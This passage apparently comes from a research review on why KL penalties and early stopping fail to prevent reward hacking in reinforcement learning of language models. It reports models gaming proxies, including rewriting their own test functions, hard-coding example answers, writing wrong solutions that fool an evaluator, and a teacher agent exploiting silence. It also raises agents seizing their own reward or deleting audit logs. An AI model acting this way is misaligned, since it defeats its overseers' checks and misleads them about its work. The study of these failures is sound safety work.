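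The team's explanation is that the penalty discourages the policy from producing responses that the reference policy seldom gives, but does very little to discourage it from dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. Suppose the reference policy uses ten methods equally often and the new policy uses only one of them. The KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, so the penalty is 0.0023 units of reward at β = 0.001 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, a small improvement on the training problems would outweigh the smaller penalty. The divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference policy's responses, would be infinite, because the new policy never uses the other nine methods. In the experiment, raising β sharply reduced the ordinary divergence after 100 steps but had much less effect on the opposite one.

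A large β also discourages better ways of reasoning, which would explain why accuracy stopped improving at β = 1.

The direction of the divergence is probably not the whole explanation. The main experiments put the K3 estimate in the loss. Tang and Munos had shown that, for a single decision, this on average penalises the opposite divergence, which does penalise abandoning methods. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different estimate, which targets the ordinary divergence. Another reason may be that both estimates use only responses sampled from the current policy. Once a method stops appearing in the samples, neither estimate includes a response that would directly make it more likely again.

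As a remedy, the team sampled answers to each problem from the reference policy until they found a correct one, and added it to the group of responses the model learned from. This alone stopped the decline. They also changed the objective so that training improved a mixture of the current and reference policies. With both changes, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 43% after 200 more steps, and the average over three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. Resetting the reference policy every 80 to 160 steps worked better than never resetting it.

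The extra samples make each step take more compute. The method also depends on the checker, because if the checker accepts an exploit, the method could preserve it as the "correct" answer.

### Loopholes found despite the penalty

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a proxy that can be exploited in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They turned real regulations into simulated tasks in which a language model proposes a strategy and another model works out the consequences and scores them. In one task, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. One high-scoring strategy is to book a cheaper flight that connects through the destination and skip the last leg, a practice the airline's rules are meant to prevent.

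The researchers removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes in each regulation, then counted how many of those loopholes the model rediscovered without being asked to look for them. Whenever it found one, the system added a rule against it to the next prompt.

To test the KL penalty, the team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, for ten rounds on each of three tasks. The table gives the share of known loopholes the model found.

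| β | Average | Insider share trading | International tax | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 67% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 67% | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The shares change in steps of 10 percentage points, so a 3-point difference in the average is one step on one task. There is no sign that a larger β reduced the number of loopholes. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3 had a larger effect, cutting the average to 57%, but it did so by reducing the variety of strategies the model could learn from.

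The measure may hide some of the penalty's effect. It counts a loophole as found if any strategy during training used it, so a penalty that made exploits ten times rarer could leave the count unchanged. Across the 32 tasks based on real regulations, sampling from the starting model before reinforcement learning found 54% of the loopholes, while reinforcement learning without a penalty found 61% in the same number of attempts. Even a policy that never moved from the reference policy would therefore find more than half. Liu, Mou and colleagues advise reading their negative results narrowly, as evidence that standard methods were insufficient in this set-up.

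Another proxy failed even though the logged KL divergence stayed low. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. In the standard version of this method, a response earns reward if its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's own attempts. After long training, the model gave the same final answer to different problems, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Most of the change was in the tokens that state the answer, a small part of a long response. The collapse did not occur when the team excluded those tokens from the training updates.

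### When the penalty preserves errors

A penalty can also prevent training from removing errors that the starting model already makes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The task consisted of 64 problems, each multiplying two single-digit numbers. The checker accepted the right answer to each problem and also one planted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong.

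In the condition with the clearest result, each planted wrong answer was accepted on only one of the 64 problems. Training without a penalty then reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where a wrong answer was rejected also made that answer less likely on the one where it was accepted.

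Li and colleagues then repeated the training with six values of β. At β = 0.3, the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed at its starting level, and accuracy was 0.821, compared with 0.978 without the penalty.

The closed-form solution explains both effects, since it leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged. Suppose the starting network gives the right answer to a problem 1% of the time and the planted wrong one 3% of the time. At β = 0.3, the best penalised policy gives them 13% and 40%. The wrong answer is still three times as likely as the right one, and nearly half the probability remains on answers that receive no reward. The penalty therefore preserves the error and limits how much the network can learn about problems it rarely solved at the start.

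The result depends on the kind of error. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, none of them trained the model away from it. At a learning rate of 0.001, the share of wrong answers then varied widely between runs, averaging 16%. At three times that rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average. In such a case, a policy held near its starting point would make fewer of these errors than an unrestrained one. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach.

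To apply this, a developer would need to know which errors the checker accepts and how often the model makes them on other problems. The experiment is also far simpler than real training, since the researchers planted the errors, each a single two-digit number. The beneficial effect also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, training without a penalty increased the share of wrong answers even when the checker accepted each planted answer on only one problem.

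## Why a small KL divergence can still permit bad behaviour

In these experiments, the penalties failed partly because they were small or because the reference policy already made the errors. Two theoretical results give reason to doubt that even a tight limit around a good reference policy would be safe. The first concerns proxies with extreme errors, which a policy can exploit while behaving normally almost all the time. The second concerns reference policies that only imitate people the developer trusts.

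### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a drastic change cheaply if it makes the change rarely. Kwa and colleagues proved that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with average proxy reward above any chosen level and KL divergence below any chosen limit. To construct one:

1. Choose the gain c that the policy should achieve and a threshold t much larger than c.
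2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same.
3. Scale down the probability of all other outputs evenly to make room.

The outputs above the threshold now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to average proxy reward. If P(X > t) is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / P(X > t)).

As t rises, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows because higher scores are rarer, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so their product goes to zero.

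Suppose the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t² under the reference distribution. The probability of a score above a million is then one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 0.1% increases the average proxy reward by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.001 × ln(10⁹) − 0.001, or about 0.02 nats. The table compares this tail with an exponential one for c = 1,000.

| Threshold t | New probability of scores above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t² | KL divergence, tail e⁻ᵗ |
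|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.5 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | about 1,000 nats |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.0002 nats | about 1,000 nats |

With the exponential tail, raising the threshold does not reduce the KL divergence, because the logarithm grows as fast as the score. Other constructions do little better, since any policy that raises the expected score by 1,000 has a divergence of at least about 993 nats.

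Kwa and colleagues also proved that for a light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL divergence limits how much its average can rise, and the possible rise goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can move by at most σ × √(2 × KL), so 0.02 nats moves it by at most 0.2σ. This also applies to true reward. If true reward is light-tailed and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can have enormous proxy reward and almost the same true reward as the reference policy.

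The result also applies to language models because the proxy scores the finished response. A policy can change how likely a response is by adjusting its token probabilities, and the divergence between the two policies' responses equals the divergence between their scores. With a KL penalty, there is no best policy for any coefficient β, because a more extreme policy always scores higher on the penalised objective.

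In the 0.02-nat example, the density ratio of the highest-scoring outputs is a billion. A quantiliser would prevent this by capping the ratio. With a cap of 1,000 and the same tail, average proxy reward cannot exceed about 63.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training may not reach them. If the reference policy produces an output once in a trillion samples, a training run of 2 million samples will almost certainly never include it and so cannot reinforce it directly. Training might still reach such outputs in stages if high-scoring outputs resemble each other, so that reinforcing one that scores 1,000 makes one that scores 10,000 more likely. A system that could work out which outputs the proxy overrates would not have to find them by chance.

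Reading outputs would be a poor way to detect the problem. If the policy exploits the proxy in 0.1% of its responses, someone who reads 100 of them has only about a 10% chance of seeing an exploit. Training logs would be more useful, since a proxy score of a million would stand out.

Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and true reward might then grow too. They are more concerned about a fixed KL target, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme the exploits are. Improving ordinary responses uses up divergence that could go towards exploits. Once exploits score highly enough, the policy gains more by giving up quality than by exploiting less often, so true reward probably returns to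 about its starting level.

Bounding the proxy reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so capping the reward at some maximum gain or loss leaves the agent with no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

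Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores on ordinary responses looked roughly normally distributed. They also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, Starling and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores were again roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal.

Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the team also used a search algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and its log probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in proxy reward. Selecting ordinary high-scoring responses would increase the proxy reward far more at the same divergence.

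The measurements are consistent with light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the two reward models date from 2024 or earlier. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the error is light-tailed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, accept that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but makes extreme scores dominate the average. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with a KL penalty, and tracked the scores of a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Gold reward rose and then collapsed, while proxy reward generally kept rising.

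They then replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. At order 2, it is the log of the average density ratio, so a few huge ratios can dominate it. KL divergence takes the logs before averaging, which reduces the influence of huge ratios. In the earlier example, KL divergence is 0.02 nats and order-2 Rényi divergence is 13.8 nats. With orders from 2 to 10, gold reward usually rose and then levelled off.

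The comparison favours Rényi divergence because every run used β = 1. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty, and some of the stability may come from weaker optimisation. Zhang and colleagues also proved that bounding Rényi divergence bounds average proxy reward for a class of heavy tails. The class excludes power laws such as 1/t². For power laws, the bound holds only if the order is high enough, which for 1/t² means any order above 2.

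Another experiment used a policy trained to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with sequences of tokens that need not make sense as text. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. A reward model's scores on ordinary responses may therefore be a poor guide to the scores that strong optimisation can find.

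### The dispute over independence

Kwa and colleagues proved a more reassuring result for cases where true reward V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. In these cases, average true reward under the best penalised policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The heavy-tailed theorem does not require V and X to be independent.

The formula for that policy shows why. It multiplies each output's reference probability by

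exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Average true reward is then exactly what it would be with a perfect proxy and the same β. (The tails have to be thinner than exponential, or the weights have no finite sum once β is small enough.)

The independence assumption is doubtful for real proxies, and Kwa and colleagues concede that the result fails if the assumption is relaxed in the obvious ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi are more optimistic about dependent light-tailed errors, but their proof covers only the jointly normal case. That excludes the earlier counterexample, in which the proxy is wrong only on middling outputs and true reward stops growing. A developer who has found that a proxy's errors are light-tailed therefore still needs to know what kind of output the proxy overrates.

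### An imitation is not the person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem that arises even if every reward lies between 0 and 1. Developers want a policy that stays close to the behaviour of people they trust, but in practice they penalise its divergence from a model that has learned to predict those people.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so A can be near B, and B near C, while A is far from C. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the audit logs, but a model of the engineer, trained on limited data, gives deletion a 1% probability. The engineer's KL divergence from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation. A policy that always deletes the logs has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the model, but an infinite divergence from the engineer.

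Training a model to predict a person's behaviour keeps only the divergence from the person to the model small. This divergence heavily penalises the model for giving too little probability to something the person does, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things the person never does. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those small probabilities.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence is worse. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, the agent increases the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy. Even if the reference policy imitated the trusted person perfectly, a limit of 1% would allow a 1% chance of an action that person never takes, whereas a finite KL limit would rule that action out.

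### Why new situations weaken the constraint

Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, to see whether better prediction would solve the problem. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could describe how the person chooses actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler descriptions count for more. The predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person.

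Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. The main theorem says that there is now a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward and has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ × ln 2 nats for the rest of the agent's life. (Cohen and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, Δ / ln 2.) Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the proxy reward, the event E and a number that fixes how much reward to aim for, plus a constant for the planning code. The proof works as follows:

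1. Take any program that describes the person. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the person will maximise the proxy reward.
2. The second version is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Before E happens, both versions make identical predictions, so no observation of the person can change their relative weights.
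4. When E happens, the second versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The predictor therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximising policy gives it, which limits the KL divergence to Δ × ln 2.

If Δ were 100 bits, for example, switching to maximising would add at most about 69 nats of KL divergence, however long the agent then continued. The agent can also imitate the predictor until a suitable event occurs, adding no KL divergence in the meantime.

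More data on the person helps very little. Events that have already happened no longer count as new, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe as the data grows. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

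The theorem shows that the dangerous amount of divergence does not grow with the length of the agent's life. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token looks strict, but over 100,000 tokens it adds up to 1,000 nats. The theorem does not show that every tight limit fails. A program of only 1,000 bits corresponds to 693 nats, so a budget of 20 nats for the agent's whole life might exclude the policy in the proof. The theorem also relies on Solomonoff induction, which cannot be computed. The result matters only if near-maximal proxy reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues argue is true for a capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

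### The silent teacher

To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as the reference policy. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

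An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. At some settings the agent found a high-scoring strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, and at higher settings it never started to learn. The team therefore built a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation into the agent's network. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

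The agents learned to say nothing. With 20 nats, the agent used enough of its KL budget early on to establish a pattern in which teacher and student exchanged empty lines. After a few of these, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing the pattern added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more student replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent used most of its budget on the same strategy but could not always keep the student silent.

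GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the less optimised policy, with margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Less optimised policy judged better | Less optimised policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
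| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A KL limit of 10 nats lets the agent's typical conversations be about 22,000 times as likely under its own policy as under the model that imitates teachers. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. But nobody counted such conversations, and Mixtral's training text may contain badly formatted transcripts with empty lines.

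The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can use a small KL budget to steer a predictor into a simple pattern that people would seldom follow. It does not test whether maximising reward is itself simple to describe, since silence is a simple strategy for unrelated reasons. It also did not include budgets below 10 nats, so the results do not show whether any amount of optimisation against this proxy would have improved the teacher.

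### Total divergence and divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and continued training. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although halving the budget per token might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. Most of the divergence occurs when an agent switches to the new pattern, so a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit with little added divergence. A policy that diverges by 15 nats at the start and not at all afterwards averages 0.06 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.0015 over 10,000.

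The same problem affects agents that act in the world. Suppose a car's reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving off a cliff road at each step, and the new policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The divergence is only 0.006 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance of a crash rises from 0.1% to 63%. The total divergence, about 3.7 nats, is a clearer sign of the danger.

One proposed remedy, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, is to compare the share of time each policy spends in each situation-action pair (its occupancy measure). In the example, this would show how much more time the car spends at the bottom of the cliff. But if the comparison uses KL divergence, heavy-tailed error can make it fail in the same way as before.

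A total budget also has a drawback, because the divergence from useful changes, such as slightly better wording throughout a long document, grows in proportion to length. At 0.05 nats per token, it reaches 500 nats over 10,000 tokens, and a budget that large would also let the policy switch abruptly to a very different pattern. A commenter in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural, and that a model could still write elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

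### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, a pessimistic imitator based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. Like the ideal predictor, it considers many descriptions of the trusted person, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible description gives it. Suppose one description gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then takes A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the person for help the remaining 10%. It gives zero probability to any action that at least one plausible description rules out.

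If the true description is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A policy therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

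A description counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all descriptions with higher weights. To keep the true description in the plausible set with probability 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the true description's starting weight. Nobody knows that weight, and it could be tiny. A smaller α admits more descriptions, so they differ more and the imitator asks for help more often. In theory these requests become rare, because the cube of their probability, summed over all time, is finite.

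Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible description. They therefore report no experiments with the imitator.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that can be computed for existing models. The method assumes that at least s of k models are safe, but it does not require knowing which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random, draws an output from it, and computes the probability that each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing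 after R rounds, it abstains. With three models and s = 2, it always rejects an output that only one model would ever produce. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, so the method protects against a flaw in one model but not one that all of them share.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead has an agent ask a mentor whenever its situation is unlike those it has already asked about. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor would.

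In the forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that if a system can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour as well. The first commenter thought rewards extrapolate further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit a superhuman system, and aim for performance somewhat better than human without being catastrophic.

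## Early stopping and how to know when to stop

Any developer can use early stopping, whereas nobody can yet build Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator. Early stopping limits the number of training steps, either by ending the run at a chosen step or by going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). Each step changes the policy only slightly, so fewer steps usually mean weaker optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, but stopping early also saves computation. To choose the step, however, the developer has to know roughly when true reward will stop rising.

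A stopping time from one run is a poor guide to the next. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge that they had biased by adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. On one set of instructions, reward hacking took hold at step 116 with a bonus for certain words, at step 301 with one for a certain format and at step 478 with one for self-praise. Across all eight combinations of two datasets and four biases, the earliest onset was at step 68, and in two combinations hacking never took hold. The model tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature was already common in good responses, probably because training then reinforced both together.

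### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that stops optimisation before true reward can begin to fall. It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each situation. A policy's average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point in space and the reward function as a direction, with policies further along that direction earning more reward.

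The angle between the proxy and true reward directions measures how much they disagree, once the parts that no policy can influence are removed. At 0° they rank all policies identically. Moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises true reward if the angle is below 90°, but lowers it if the angle is above 90°. However, the possible policies fill a bounded shape with flat sides. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and true reward may fall along the new path.

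In an invented two-dimensional example, the possible policies fill a rectangle, and training starts 4 units south of its northern edge and 8 units west of its eastern edge. Proxy reward rises by 0.6 for each unit east and 0.8 for each unit north. Training therefore moves the policy north-east until it reaches the northern edge, then east along that edge to the corner. Two possible true rewards, A and B, are each at an angle of about 53° to the proxy. A falls by 0.28 per unit east and rises by 0.96 per unit north, while B rises by 1 per unit east and does not change with movement north.

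| Stage | Units east, north | Proxy reward | True reward A | True reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern edge | 3, 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Corner | 8, 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |

Both possible true rewards, A and B, rise equally up to the edge. After the turn, A falls while B keeps rising, and a developer who knows only the proxy and the angle cannot tell which is the true reward.

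The rule stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate, where θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible. In the example, the rate is 1 before the edge and 0.6 along it. Since sin 53° is about 0.8, the threshold is about 0.8 and training stops at the edge, with a true reward of 3 in either case. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and training could safely continue to the corner.

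The proof starts from a step that makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. That step makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true reward's direction, so true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°. This requires cos φ, which is the proxy's rate of gain as a fraction of its maximum, to be less than sin θ.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made proxies by mixing each true reward with a random one in different proportions. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs, and the rule prevented all of these falls.

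Compared with full optimisation of the proxy, the rule also lost about 10% of true reward on average in the randomly generated worlds and about 44% in a grid with a cliff. Much of this loss came from runs in which true reward would have kept rising. Even among the runs where true reward did fall, a fitted line suggests that stopping early helped on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the achievable range. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule therefore suits tasks where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

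The stopping rule would be difficult to apply to a language model. Every partial text counts as a separate situation, so a developer could only estimate the occupancy measure from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The developer also needs an upper bound on the angle, perhaps from expert ratings of some of the policy's behaviour. If the bound is too low, the policy may in the worst case lose as much true reward as it would without the rule.

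Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the rule to decide when to run expensive, trusted evaluations. Training would run on the proxy until the rule's stopping condition was met. A trusted evaluation would then provide a more accurate proxy and a smaller angle, and training would continue. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if repeated evaluations reduce the angle to zero.

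### Why a plateau does not mark the peak

Many developers stop when a training curve levels off. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) warns that true reward may not level off when proxy reward does, and may start to fall while the proxy is still improving. Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, while proxy B overrates a worthless output that the reference policy produces half the time. The table, calculated from Wahi's figures, shows the best policy under a KL penalty as the coefficient β decreases.

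| β | Proxy A: proxy reward | Proxy A: true reward | Proxy B: proxy reward | Proxy B: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

With proxy A, true reward peaks when proxy reward is about 0.79, but the proxy's curve shows no sign of this peak. A developer who waits for the curve to flatten loses more than a third of the true reward. With proxy B, true reward falls from the start, although the proxy's curve rises and levels off as it would in a successful run.

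### Stopping on a separate evaluation

An alternative is to watch a score that training does not optimise. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule for platforms that train many models at once. The platform halts a run after the model's score on a separate evaluation, such as a held-out benchmark, falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

The simulation used to test the rule had 200 training jobs on 64 GPUs, with artificial curves for training loss and evaluation score. About 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning against a reward model. In 60% of these, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, which counted as reward hacking. In the others it kept rising, with some noise.

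| Stopping rule | Stopped runs that were hacking (precision) | Hacking runs stopped | Other runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The fixed rule stopped every reinforcement learning run, so its precision equals the share of those runs that were hacking. Training loss performed poorly because the simulation is designed so that loss levels off at the same stage in healthy and hacking runs. Real loss curves might be more or less informative.

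The rule works only if evaluations are frequent enough. It saved 24% of the planned computation with evaluations after every 5% of training, 10% at the default interval of 15%, and less than 1% at an interval of 30%. At the 30% interval, the platform evaluates a run 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, so if the score peaks at around 65%, the run ends before two evaluations can show a fall.

Noise in the evaluations also affects the rule's accuracy. When the random error in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where hacking lowered the score by 0.1 to 0.3, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, precision was 91% and the rule caught 89% of hacking runs, and at 0.12 these figures were 81% and 70%. The simulation favours the rule because its healthy runs never level off for long. When the true score is flat, three scores with independent errors come out in descending order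 one time in six, so the rule would soon halt a run that had merely paused. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the rule on records of real training runs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run where such a rule would have helped. The reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Stopping on validation accuracy can avoid the collapse, but it leaves the evaluator's weakness in place for the next run. Supplying correct answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to keep training stable.

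### Unfamiliar responses as a warning

Trusted evaluations cost money, so a signal that developers could compute for every response would be useful. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built one into the reward model. Their reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256, and training encourages it to keep only the information that predicts labellers' preferences. The signal works as follows:

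1. Compute these numbers for many responses from the reference policy, and record their average and how they vary.
2. For each new response, measure the distance from that average in units of the usual variation. If reference responses typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance.
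3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would lie so far out. With 128 numbers that follow a normal distribution, the squared distance averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168.
4. Track the share of flagged responses during training.

This share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, around when responses became repetitive, evasive or needlessly cautious. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to both one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty.

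The signal detects unfamiliar responses, so it could flag an unusually good one and would miss an exploit that the reference policy often uses. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representations did not reliably correspond to reward hacking, so a developer would also have to train the special reward model. GPT-4 used a list of three known faults to decide which responses counted as hacked, so the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of exploit.

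### Predicting the onset before training

A forecast of hacking would let developers change a risky training plan before paying for the run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with two deliberate loopholes. One let the model write its own version of the function that was supposed to test its code, and the other let it pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited the loophole.

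For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it correctly, hacks it or does something else. At each step, it draws responses and adjusts these probabilities. The sizes of these adjustments come from real runs, including how much a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the median onset of hacking for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. The average error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe had an average error of 23.5%, because onset varied widely between repeats of the same run. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never became dominant, in which case the measure records the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error was 12.9%. The simulator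 also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order.

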